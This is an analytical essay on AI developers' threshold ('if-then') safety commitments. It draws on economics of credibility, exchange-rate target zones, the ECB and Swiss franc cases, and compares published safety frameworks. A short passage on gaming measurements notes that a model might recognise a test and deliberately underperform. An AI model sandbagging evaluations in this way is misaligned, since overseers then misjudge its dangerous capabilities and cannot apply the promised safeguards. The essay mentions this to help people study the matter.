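# Promising in advance to act at AI safety thresholds when the measurements are noisy or gamed

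## What is a threshold commitment, and what makes one believable?

A threshold commitment, also commonly called an "if-then commitment", is a public promise to take a stated action if a stated measure reaches a stated level. In AI safety, the promise usually comes from a company that builds advanced AI models. The measure is typically a test of a dangerous ability, such as helping a user make a biological weapon, and the action may be stronger safeguards, a restricted release or a pause in development. A developer publishes its thresholds and responses in a document called a safety framework.

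The idea took its present form in September 2023. On the 19th, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a policy whose most notable part, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, was a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its capabilities outran its safety procedures. A week later, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, published a general template, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted each developer to state which observations would make further scaling unsafe, which protections it relied on, how it would test, what it would do if protections lagged behind (including a pause), and how outsiders could verify all this. Part of the appeal was political, because people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could both support a rule that would constrain developers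 only if the dangerous ability appeared.

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies voluntarily committed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risk below the threshold. By February 2025, the UK government had added more organisations to the list. METR had already written, in an October 2023 revision of its proposal, that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough to contain the risk.

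### The parts of a commitment

Suppose a developer publishes this commitment: "If our model succeeds in 60 of 100 simulated break-ins to computer networks, we will not release it to the public until outside testers have spent two weeks trying and failing to make it carry out such an attack." The head of safety will declare whether the model has reached the threshold, and an auditor may read the test logs. Every part of this commitment is open to dispute, even though it sounds exact.

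| Part | In the invented promise | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | The company | Whether a new owner or chief executive would honour it |
| What the company measures | Successes in simulated break-ins | How closely the exercises resemble real networks |
| The level | 60 out of 100 | Why 60 and not 50 |
| The promised response | No public release until outside testers fail | Whether staff and chosen customers may use the model meanwhile |
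| Who decides that the model has reached the level | The head of safety | Whether management can overrule the decision |
| Who can check | An auditor with the test logs | Whether the auditor may publish what the logs show |

A more realistic case comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea, so he writes as an advocate, though he discusses the drawbacks at length. His example is an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The level is reached when the model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he specifies a chance above 10 per cent for someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. He does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

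The promised response covers two ways the advice could get out. A user might talk the model out of its refusals, so the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to do that. A thief might copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and strip out the refusals, so the developer may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model. Karnofsky adds that, in practice, such a developer would probably have to pause development once warning signs appeared.

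This threshold is much harder to measure than to write down. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, then count how many built the weapon, but nobody could allow that. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests at the time of the essay were far simpler, such as questions about chemistry and biology. Because these questions are easier than the real task, a model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Developers can therefore act when the tests suggest that the ability is close, without waiting for proof.

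Every threshold commitment involves two quantities. The true level is the capability or risk a model really has. The reading is the value a test gives for it. The company cares, or ought to care, about the true level, but it can only act on the reading.

### Promising in advance and deciding on the day

Instead of promising in advance, a company could run the tests and then do whatever seems best. It would know more by then, and it would not be bound by a rule that might turn out to be silly.

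The classic answer comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) asked why a government that always makes the best choice available may still end up with a bad result. In one of their examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them with costly dams and levees. The government may announce beforehand that it will build no levees, but people can predict that it will build them once there are houses to protect. They therefore build houses, and the government builds the levees. If people had believed the announcement, they would not have built there, and no levees would have been needed.

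Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that an action worth announcing in advance may not be worth carrying out when the time comes. It can happen without anyone being selfish or short-sighted. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for their Nobel prize, stresses that the problem arises even when a government and its citizens want the same thing. Patents are another example. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expected the government to allow that, there would be fewer inventions.

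Kydland and Prescott also wrote the difference down exactly. Let $\pi_2$ be the policy in the later period, $x_1$ what people do before it, $x_2$ what they do afterwards, and $S$ the welfare of society. A planner who chooses $\pi_2$ on the day takes $x_1$ as given. A planner who can fix $\pi_2$ in advance has one more effect to count:

$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$$

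The factor outside the bracket is how far the expected policy shifts people's early behaviour. The bracket is how much that behaviour matters, directly and through its effect on what they do later. If either is zero, deciding on the day is as good as committing in advance. This test is also useful for AI thresholds. The time-inconsistency argument for commitment depends on somebody, such as the developer's own security team or a rival, acting differently beforehand because they expect the promised response.

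The invented company's promise is easy to make in January, when the safeguards team asks for money to be ready in time. In October the model succeeds in 63 of the 100 break-ins, the safeguards are unfinished, customers are waiting and a competitor has just launched. Keeping the promise now can't change how people behaved between January and October, and it would mean a costly delay. Managers will find reasons to make an exception. If the staff foresaw this in January, they will have planned for the exception instead of the delay.

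The parallel with the flood plain is imperfect, because refusing to build levees does no good once the houses are there, whereas holding back a dangerous model may still prevent harm. A company convinced that its model would cause a disaster, and that the disaster would ruin it, hardly needs a promise to hold back. The case is harder when the evidence is unclear and most of the possible harm would fall on other people, while the company would bear all the losses from delay. A threshold commitment then has to withstand both an ordinary conflict of interest and the problem that Kydland and Prescott described.

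The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that it may help someone in this position to remove some of their own options. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit is useless, because the seller knows he would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $19,000 would then cost him $24,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes his claim true, and a seller who can see the bet has reason to believe it.

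Schelling noticed that the seller could still offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. This kind of commitment moves the negotiation to the third party, so it holds only if that party is hard to reach or has little reason to give way. When an AI developer gives a veto to its own board, the third party is easy to reach. Schelling also pointed out that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, which helps them because nobody could otherwise rely on their contracts. A purely voluntary safety framework gives outsiders no such means of enforcement, and the company that wrote it can change it.

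### What makes the promise credible

A commitment is credible to the extent that others, including the developer's own staff, expect the developer to carry out the promised response. This requires that the developer can carry it out, that it would lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it, and that others would see if it broke the promise.

It is easy to overlook whether a company is able to keep its commitment. A company that has published a model's weights cannot restrict the model afterwards, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. The promised safeguards may also not exist yet. When Karnofsky wrote, getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably was an unsolved problem, and a company that promises a safeguard nobody knows how to build has in effect promised a pause.

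The condition on losses is a matter of arithmetic, at least in outline. Let $C$ be what the promised response costs the company, $L$ what a known breach would cost it in resignations, lost contracts and harsher regulation, and $p$ the chance that a breach comes to light. On self-interest alone, the company keeps its word if

$$pL > C.$$

As an invented example, if a delay costs a company $300 million and a discovered breach costs it $1 billion, the company expects to lose less by keeping its promise as long as the chance of discovery is above 30 per cent. If a rival's launch doubles the cost of delay, that threshold rises to 60 per cent. Nobody knows the real values, and the cost of delay, $C$, probably rises as the market grows. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he looked to outside auditors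 and regulation to change their incentives.

Visibility depends on how the company words the promise. Schelling observed that a company can pledge its reputation only if both the promise and the outcome become public. In 1950, for example, the American agency that administered Marshall Plan aid announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to others. The plan was not believable because the agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's allotment. Schelling recommended leaving as little room for judgment as possible, even if the limits were somewhat arbitrary. He also doubted that a threat was best tied to a single critical point. Small penalties for small steps are easier to believe, and the early ones show that the later ones will come.

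The Seoul text only partly meets this standard. It says it should be possible to assess whether a developer has breached its thresholds. But it also lets companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the companies themselves judge what is disproportionate. They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

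How visible a breach is also depends on who is looking. Staff see test results and internal arguments that stay inside the company, and they can object, resign or tell outsiders. Rivals want to know whether others would match their restraint or exploit it. METR expected that worry and suggested that developers reserve the right to continue in some circumstances, as long as they said openly that they were doing so and that it was no longer safe. Governments can ask for confidential details and turn a promise into law. The public mostly sees what the company chooses to publish, so it is the easiest audience to reassure and the least able to catch a breach.

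### Three ways for a reading to go wrong

A company can keep its promise and still release a model it should have held back, because the promise depends on a measurement that may be wrong. There are three kinds of measurement error, and they need different remedies.

Noise is random error, and it shrinks as testers measure more. Suppose the model in the invented example would succeed in 58 per cent of break-ins over a very long series of attempts. One set of 100 attempts might give 55 successes and another 62, so whether the company must delay would depend on chance alone. Noise can also cause false alarms, and METR was unsure whether anyone could build tests that caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

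Bias is error in one direction, and repeating the same kind of measurement does not remove it. If testers never give the model the software tools a real attacker would use, it will score too low in every run, and further runs will only make the wrong estimate more precise. The remedy is better elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Bias can also inflate scores, because a model that has memorised similar tasks from its training data may look more capable than it is.

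Gaming means changing the reading without changing the true level. The company might train its model to fail those 100 exercises even though the model can still break into other networks. A model might also do this by itself, if it recognises a test and deliberately performs badly.

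## How can a believed promise reduce the action that is later needed?

Suppose for now that every measurement is exact, so nobody can dispute whether a model has reached a threshold. Economists have worked out in detail how a promise to act at a threshold can have effects before that threshold is reached in the case of exchange rates. If a central bank promises to act when the exchange rate reaches a certain level, the promise can move the market long before then, leaving the bank with less to do.

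A target zone is a central bank's promise to keep its currency's exchange rate within a band. Krugman (1988), in *Target Zones and Exchange Rate Dynamics*, showed that the rate does not move freely inside the band if traders look ahead. Because they expect the bank to step in at the edge, they already trade differently when the rate is some way from it. The published version, Krugman (1991), became the starting point for most later work on target zones.

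### The model, step by step

Let $s$ be the logarithm of the exchange rate, meaning the price of foreign money in home money. A higher $s$ is a weaker home currency, and a change of 0.01 is roughly 1 per cent. Two things determine $s$. The first is $k$, the "fundamentals", which lumps together the home money supply and every outside influence on the currency. The second is the change that traders expect. If they think a currency is about to lose value they sell it now, and their selling weakens it today. In symbols,

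$$s = k + \gamma\,\frac{E[ds]}{dt},$$

where $E[ds]/dt$ is the expected rate of change and $\gamma$ is how strongly today's rate responds to it.

The fundamentals follow a random walk with volatility $\sigma$, so the next move is as likely to be up as down. The central bank promises to hold $k$ between $-K$ and $K$. It can do this because it controls the money supply, which is part of $k$. The bank does nothing while $k$ is between these limits. If outside influences would push $k$ above $K$, it shrinks the money supply by just enough to prevent it, and at $-K$ it does the reverse.

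Without the promise, traders would expect no change on average, the second term would vanish, and $s$ would equal $k$. With the promise, $s$ is some curve $s(k)$, and the task is to find its shape. The average change in a curve along a random walk depends on how the curve bends:

$$\frac{E[ds]}{dt} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,s''(k).$$

Where the curve bends downward, a step up in $k$ raises $s$ by less than an equal step down would lower it. On average $s$ therefore falls, even though $k$ on average stays where it is. Putting this into the first equation gives

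$$s(k) = k + \frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{2}\,s''(k).$$

So the gap between $s$ and $k$ must be proportional to its own second derivative, which is a property of exponential functions. The general solution is $s = k + Ae^{\rho k} + Be^{-\rho k}$, with

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\gamma\sigma^2}}.$$

The band is symmetric around zero, so $s$ must be zero when $k$ is. That forces $B = -A$ and leaves

$$s(k) = k + 2A\sinh(\rho k),$$

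where $\sinh(x)$ is short for $(e^x - e^{-x})/2$.

Only $A$ is still unknown, and the edge of the band settles it. Imagine that the curve were still rising when $k$ reached $K$. At that point $k$ can fall but the bank will not let it rise, so $s$ could only fall too, and every trader would know it. Selling foreign money at the edge would be a nearly sure profit. (A random walk covers ground in proportion to the square root of time, so over a very short interval the expected rate of fall would be infinite.) Traders would sell before the edge to get ahead of the fall, and their selling would lower the curve there. They stop only when no predictable fall is left, which requires that $s$ no longer responds to $k$ at the edge. The curve must be flat there:

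$$s'(K) = 1 + 2A\rho\cosh(\rho K) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = -\frac{1}{2\rho\cosh(\rho K)}.$$

Since $A$ is negative, the curve lies below the line $s = k$ in the upper half of the band and above it in the lower half. At the upper edge the rate is

$$s(K) = K - \frac{\tanh(\rho K)}{\rho}.$$

The last term is the part of the move in fundamentals that never reaches the exchange rate, because traders expect the bank to act.

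The effect is large in a numerical example. If $\gamma = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $K = 0.1$, fundamentals typically move about 10 per cent in a year, and the bank will act when they are 10 per cent from the centre. Then $\rho$ is about 14.1.

| Fundamentals | Exchange rate with no promise | Exchange rate with a fully believed promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 8% | 8% | 3.5% |
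| 10% | 10% | 3.7% |

The rate stays within about 3.7 per cent of the centre while fundamentals move by up to 10 per cent either way. One can see why when fundamentals are 8 per cent above the centre and the rate is 3.5 per cent above it. If fundamentals rose another point, the rate would rise only to 3.7 per cent, whereas if they fell a point, it would fall to 3.2. If nobody expected the bank to help, it would have to step in as soon as fundamentals had moved 3.7 per cent to keep the rate within the same range.

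The bank gains more when the fundamentals are more volatile. If $\sigma$ were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the rate would move within a range of about 6.5 per cent either way, because traders in the middle of the band would have little reason to think about a distant edge.

### A promise that traders only half believe

All of this assumes that nobody doubts the bank. Krugman also worked out what happens when traders give the bank only a probability $\phi$ of keeping its word. For this it is easier to state the promise as a limit on the rate itself, here 3.7 per cent. When the rate gets to the limit, the bank faces a test. If it acts, Krugman assumed, everyone believes it from then on and the rate drops to the fully believed curve. If it does nothing, the promise is dead and the rate jumps to $k$. Traders cannot be expecting a jump in either direction on average, or they would already have traded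 on it, so the limit $\bar{s}$ must be the average of the two outcomes:

$$\bar{s} = \phi\,s(k') + (1-\phi)\,k'.$$

Here $k'$ is how far fundamentals have moved when the test comes. Solving this for the same numbers gives:

| Chance that traders give the bank of acting | Move in fundamentals that brings on the test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 0% | 3.7% |

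A fully believed promise gives the bank 6.3 points of extra room. At 90 per cent belief the bank has 3.6 points, a loss of over two-fifths of the benefit, and at 50 per cent it has only 1.3. The exact figures are specific to this example, but the pattern means that a fairly credible promise may be much less effective than a fully believed one. The promise is also tested sooner when traders doubt it.

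### The bond purchases that never happened

In the summer of 2012, investors were charging the Italian and Spanish governments high interest rates, partly because they feared the euro would break up. Such a fear can be self-fulfilling, because a government that pays more interest is more likely to run out of money. On 26 July, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), declared that within its mandate the bank would do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. On 6 September, the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set out the terms. Under Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), the ECB could buy government bonds from the investors who held them if strict conditions were in force. According to NDTV's *ECB says no limit on new bond buys; benchmark rate unchanged*, Draghi told reporters that the bank had set no limit in advance on how much it might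 buy.

Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2016), in *The financial and macroeconomic effects of the OMT announcements*, estimated the effect of the announcements alone. They measured how bond yields, the interest rates investors demand, moved on announcement days, and allowed for other economic news released around the same time. Yields on two-year Italian and Spanish bonds fell by about 2 percentage points. German and French yields of the same maturity did not change, as one would expect if the promise worked by calming fears about particular countries.

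The ECB has never bought a bond under the programme, which makes it an unusually clear example of a promise that worked without the promised action. The reason is similar to the one in Krugman's model, because a bond's price today depends on what investors expect to happen to it. A study of a few announcement days can show that yields fell sharply, but not how long they would have stayed high without the promise. It is also unknown whether the ECB would have gone through with very large purchases. Investors evidently thought it likely enough, and the promise was easier to believe because a central bank can create the money it has promised to spend.

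### The Swiss franc floor

The Swiss promise of the same period went less smoothly. Worried investors were buying francs for safety. The euro fell from more than 1.67 francs in October 2007 to about 1.01 on 9 August 2011 (Lera and Sornette, 2015, *Currency target zone modeling*). On 6 September the Swiss National Bank announced that it would no longer tolerate a rate below 1.20 francs per euro. It said it would enforce this floor "with the utmost determination" and was prepared to buy foreign currency without limit. This was a one-sided target zone, with a minimum rate but no maximum.

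The commitment was unusually clear because anyone could see at any moment whether the rate was above 1.20. The bank watched the market from its opening on Sunday evening until it closed on Friday. The Swiss National Bank's *Annual Report 2012* (2013) and *Annual Report 2013* give the cost of defending the floor for the first three years, and the news outlets Business Recorder and MarketPulse reported the bank's figures for the last two.

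| Year | Foreign currency bought, in billions of francs | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 17.8 | The floor began in September |
| 2012 | 187.6 | Euro crisis, with strong demand for francs |
| 2013 | None | The rate stayed above 1.20 all year |
| 2014 | 25.8 | Pressure returned in December |
| 2015 | 86.1 | The vast majority in January, when the floor ended |

The purchases of 2012 don't prove that traders doubted the bank. In Krugman's model, even a bank that everyone trusts has to act when fundamentals reach the edge. The fundamentals in his model have no trend, so they often drift back by themselves, but in 2012 the pressure on the franc kept coming from the same side and the bank had to keep buying. The quiet year of 2013 doesn't show that belief in the floor was enough, either. By the Swiss bank's own account, the strong upward pressure on the franc lasted until the ECB announced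 OMT in September 2012. The ECB never used OMT, but announcing it had apparently taken pressure off the Swiss floor.

How the rate moved near the floor is better evidence of whether traders believed in it. Lera and Sornette took prices at ten-second intervals from September 2011 to January 2015, sorted them into 100 groups by level, and measured the average change and volatility in each group. They found that volatility shrank as the rate approached 1.20. The rate showed almost no tendency to move away from the floor, although a rate that simply bounced off it would have shown one. Traders could have easily profited from such a tendency.

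The exchange rate's volatility shrank near the floor as Krugman's curve implies. The curve is flat at the edge, so it is approximately a parabola nearby. The rate's distance from its limit then grows with the square of the fundamentals' distance from theirs, and the rate's volatility grows with the square root of its distance from the limit. At four times the distance from the floor, the rate should be twice as volatile. When Lera and Sornette estimated the power from the data instead of fixing it at one half, the fit did not improve meaningfully. In data from before the floor, volatility was roughly the same at every level.

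Most other target zones have not behaved like this. *Can one hear the shape of a target zone?* (Arcand, Hari Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reviews three decades of tests, many of them on the European currencies that governments tied together between 1979 and 1999. Krugman's curve flattens near the edges of the band, so a currency should spend most of its time there, but researchers have found little sign of that. Governments often moved the bands, which gave traders good reason to doubt them, and central banks often intervened well before a currency reached the edge. Later models that include these practices predict a weaker stabilising effect, or none when traders think the band is likely to change. Arcand and colleagues add a model in which the effect disappears once outside risk passes a certain level.

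Lera and Sornette explain the Swiss exception by the bank's rigorous defence of its floor and the unrelenting pressure that held the rate so close to the floor that the effect was easy to see. These two conditions rarely occur together. Their method was also better than most, since earlier researchers usually had to estimate the fundamentals, which nobody can observe directly. Their result is good evidence that a believed promise changes behaviour before the bank acts. But it comes from one currency under extreme conditions, and it does not show how many more francs the bank would have had to sell if nobody had believed the promise.

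The Swiss National Bank also gave no warning that it would abandon its minimum exchange rate. In mid-December 2014 the Swiss National Bank (2014) was still promising unlimited purchases of foreign currency and the utmost determination. Within days it was buying again and charging interest on deposits, according to the news service Swissinfo. On 15 January its chairman, Jordan (2015), announced in *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates* that the bank was ending the minimum rate with immediate effect. The franc rose by 20 per cent, according to The Express Tribune's *Market impact* (2015).

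The bank could not run out of francs, but it decided that keeping the promise was no longer worth the cost. In Swissinfo's *National Bank head defends currency move*, Jordan put that cost at 100 billion francs a month, which would have reached about a year's Swiss economic output in six months. In April, Jordan (2015) told shareholders in *The Swiss National Bank's monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate* that the purchases would have had to be permanent and grow rapidly, and that the bank might have lost its ability to conduct monetary policy. Jordan was defending his own decision, and nobody can check his forecast, but the purchases of January 2015 were very large on any count.

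Jordan also said, in an interview reported by Swissinfo, that the conditions for giving up the floor had long been under discussion. One was that diverging policies abroad would force the bank to buy more and more. An escape clause is a published condition under which a promise lapses, but the bank kept its condition private while publicly promising unlimited purchases. If it had published the condition, traders would have been less surprised in January. They would also have had less reason to trust the floor whenever the condition looked close to being met, so by Krugman's arithmetic they would have tested it sooner.

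### What carries over to AI developers

Unlike an exchange rate, a capability score does not respond to expectations. A model that can carry out 60 of 100 simulated break-ins will not complete fewer because people expect its developer to hold it back. The score therefore resembles $k$, with no second term to pull it toward the centre, so there is no reason for it to flatten out as it nears a threshold. It also does not drift back by itself. Developers train new models to be more capable than the old ones, so the pressure comes steadily from one side, as it did on the franc in 2012. There is no reason to expect the 3.7 per cent, or the curve behind it, to have a counterpart in AI safety.

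The developer does respond to expectations. Months before a model reaches the threshold, the developer's managers decide how many people to put on safeguards, how much to spend on protecting the model's weights, and whether to plan a launch date around unfinished work. If they expect that being unready will lead to a pause, they have a reason to prepare. Kydland and Prescott's case for commitment depends on this kind of early behaviour, which for AI thresholds is mainly preparation.

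Traders can also change their minds in seconds, while a developer may need most of a year to build and test a safeguard. A promise that people start to believe late still calms a market, but it is of little use to a developer that no longer has time to prepare. It is also harder to tell whether people believe a developer's promise, because no price shows whether its engineers expect their chief executive to delay a launch, whereas in 2012 anyone could look up the Italian bond yield and see that investors believed the ECB.

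### When it pays to prepare

A small calculation shows how belief in a promise can decide the outcome. A developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its next model will reach a threshold. It has promised to pause any model that reaches the threshold unless certain safeguards are already in place. Preparing the safeguards now would mean a loss of 30 units, while pausing to build them in a hurry would mean a loss of 100.

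Let $q$ be the developer's estimate of the chance that, if it is caught unprepared, somebody will really enforce the pause. Then its expected loss from not preparing is

$$0.8 \times q \times 100 = 80q.$$

Preparation pays if $80q$ is more than 30, which means if $q$ is above 37.5 per cent. Writing $h$ for the chance of reaching the threshold, $D$ for the cost of an enforced pause and $c$ for the cost of preparation, the general condition is

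$$q > \frac{c}{hD}.$$

The next table follows the example through to its end, on the assumption that the developer's estimate of enforcement is correct.

| Chance of enforcement | Expected loss if unprepared | What the developer does | Chance that a pause happens | Chance that the model goes ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Does not prepare | 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 16 | Does not prepare | 16% | 64% |
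| 35% | 28 | Does not prepare | 28% | 52% |
| 40% | 32 | Prepares | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 72 | Prepares | 0% | 0% |

When the chance of enforcement is above 37.5 per cent, the developer prepares and nobody has to impose the pause. Below that, the developer reaches the threshold unprepared four times out of five, and then either pauses and loses 100 or breaks its promise. Pauses are most frequent just below 37.5 per cent, where enforcement is fairly common but not likely enough to make the developer prepare. The number of pauses is therefore a poor measure of whether a commitment works. Zero pauses may mean that everybody believed the promise or that nobody did. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from the history of real thresholds about what developers did beforehand.

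This example has a single jump because it contains one developer with one choice, whereas on Krugman's curve every bit of doubt weakens the promise's effect. A real company has many teams and many safeguards, some cheap and some expensive. With the other numbers unchanged, a safeguard that costs 10 is worth preparing if enforcement is more than 12.5 per cent likely, and one that costs 50 is worth preparing if enforcement is more than 62.5 per cent likely. More safeguards therefore get prepared as belief in enforcement grows, but one that costs more than 80 is not worth preparing in advance even if enforcement is certain.

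A distant threshold has a similar effect. If the developer thought the chance of reaching it was only 25 per cent, its expected loss from being unprepared would be at most 25, and it would not spend 30 to avoid that. It might change its mind as the model improved, but by then there might be too little time to prepare. This is one reason for an alert line, a lower level at which preparation has to begin.

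The example's most important assumption is that preparation is possible. If it is not, even a fully believed promise leads to a pause. Suppose preparation works half the time. The expected saving is then $40q$, so the developer prepares only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 75 per cent. Even if it prepares, it reaches the threshold without working safeguards 40 per cent of the time and has to pause. If preparation has less than a 37.5 per cent chance of working, it is not worthwhile on these numbers, even if the developer is certain of enforcement.

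The promised response must also depend on whether the developer has prepared. A developer that promised to stop at the threshold whatever safeguards it had would lose 100 either way, so it would not spend the 30 on safeguards. It could avoid the pause only by keeping the model less capable or keeping the reading down. A commitment worded as "We will not release the model until these protections pass this test" therefore rewards early work on the protections, unlike one worded as "we will stop at this level."

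The developer is also not usually a single person who bears both the 30 and the 100. The head of a product team may gain from an early launch and leave the losses from a later pause to a successor. When the developer enforces its own promise, $q$ is its staff's guess about what their management will do under pressure. The Swiss bank's promise lasted over three years, then failed within weeks when it became more expensive to keep. A developer's staff may reasonably wonder whether their company's promise would also fail if a rival launched first.

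The cost of 100 also leaves out harm to other people, so a developer whose belief is 35 per cent can rationally leave the work undone even if the danger to others is enormous. Any other reason to prepare lowers the belief required. For example, if customers would pay 10 more for a model with the safeguards in place, the net cost of preparing falls to 20 and the required belief to 25 per cent.

Finally, in the example, both the developer and whoever enforces the promise know the model's true level. Random measurement error would sometimes let an unprepared developer escape the pause, and a developer that could lower the reading for less than 30 might prefer to do that.

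## What have AI developers promised to do at their thresholds?

Under most published thresholds, a developer whose model reaches the level may continue as long as certain safeguards are in place. The frameworks differ much more on what happens when the safeguards are not ready.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but no new version seems to have appeared by the end of November. Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026. The terms for Meta and xAI come from their frameworks of February and August 2025, respectively, which may have changed since. The table shows one level from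 each framework.

| Developer | Example of a level | Promised response | Who decides | Who may change the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress at "double the rate" because of automated research | Security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, public risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting a separate trust |
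| OpenAI | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Safeguards during development as well as before release, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | Management, on the same advice |
| Google | Help with biological or cyber attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Release only after an internal body accepts the case that the model is safe | Internal governance bodies | Google |
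| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack | Stop development and limit access to a few experts | Senior managers | Meta |
| xAI | Dishonest answers in at least 1 of 2 cases on a public test | No deployment at or above that rate | xAI | xAI |

### Adding safeguards and stopping

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI says it will halt further development, which might mean stopping a training run, until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

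The word "sufficiently" is the weak point. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, welcomed its clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is serious because, if OpenAI can wait until it reaches a threshold to decide how sure it needs to be, its staff can expect management to accept unfinished safeguards and have less reason to finish them early.

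Meta's 2025 framework distinguishes more sharply between withholding a model and stopping its development. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help toward a catastrophic attack, and it would stop developing one that uniquely enabled such an attack. It promised to protect a model that uniquely enabled an attack from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google has been more tentative about stopping. In version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, it wrote that its plan for a model with inadequate safeguards "may involve" pausing deployment or further development.

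Anthropic has moved furthest from a promise to stop. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace. For each threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

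The two lists differ widely at the automated-research threshold, which concerns AI that does or greatly speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to withstand most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, and test its models for dangerous tendencies. Most of this company list describes work rather than a result like the one in the industry list, so Anthropic could complete every project and still have weights that a state could steal.

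The company has a firmer plan for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including filters that block dangerous requests and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. It expects to meet the industry standard here too, but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

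Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment of models past the automated-research threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument about its own model, Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

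This leaves out the case where a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where neither situation applies, but does not promise to. A close race between developers who cannot see each other's safeguards seems at least as likely as either situation the promise covers.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. These counts do not distinguish firm promises from tentative ones, and METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. A count of only the companies that promise to stop training whatever their rivals do would now be lower.

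### What happens if a rival goes ahead

In 2023, METR suggested that developers might reserve the right to continue if others did, as long as they said so openly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this, saying the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would still keep its safeguards "at a more protective level".

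Anthropic's duty to delay begins only once it has good evidence about its rivals, whereas OpenAI's requirements apply until it has confirmed that a rival has changed the situation. If nobody knows what the rivals are doing, only OpenAI is bound. Since developers keep their unreleased models secret, this difference may matter more than the conditions themselves.

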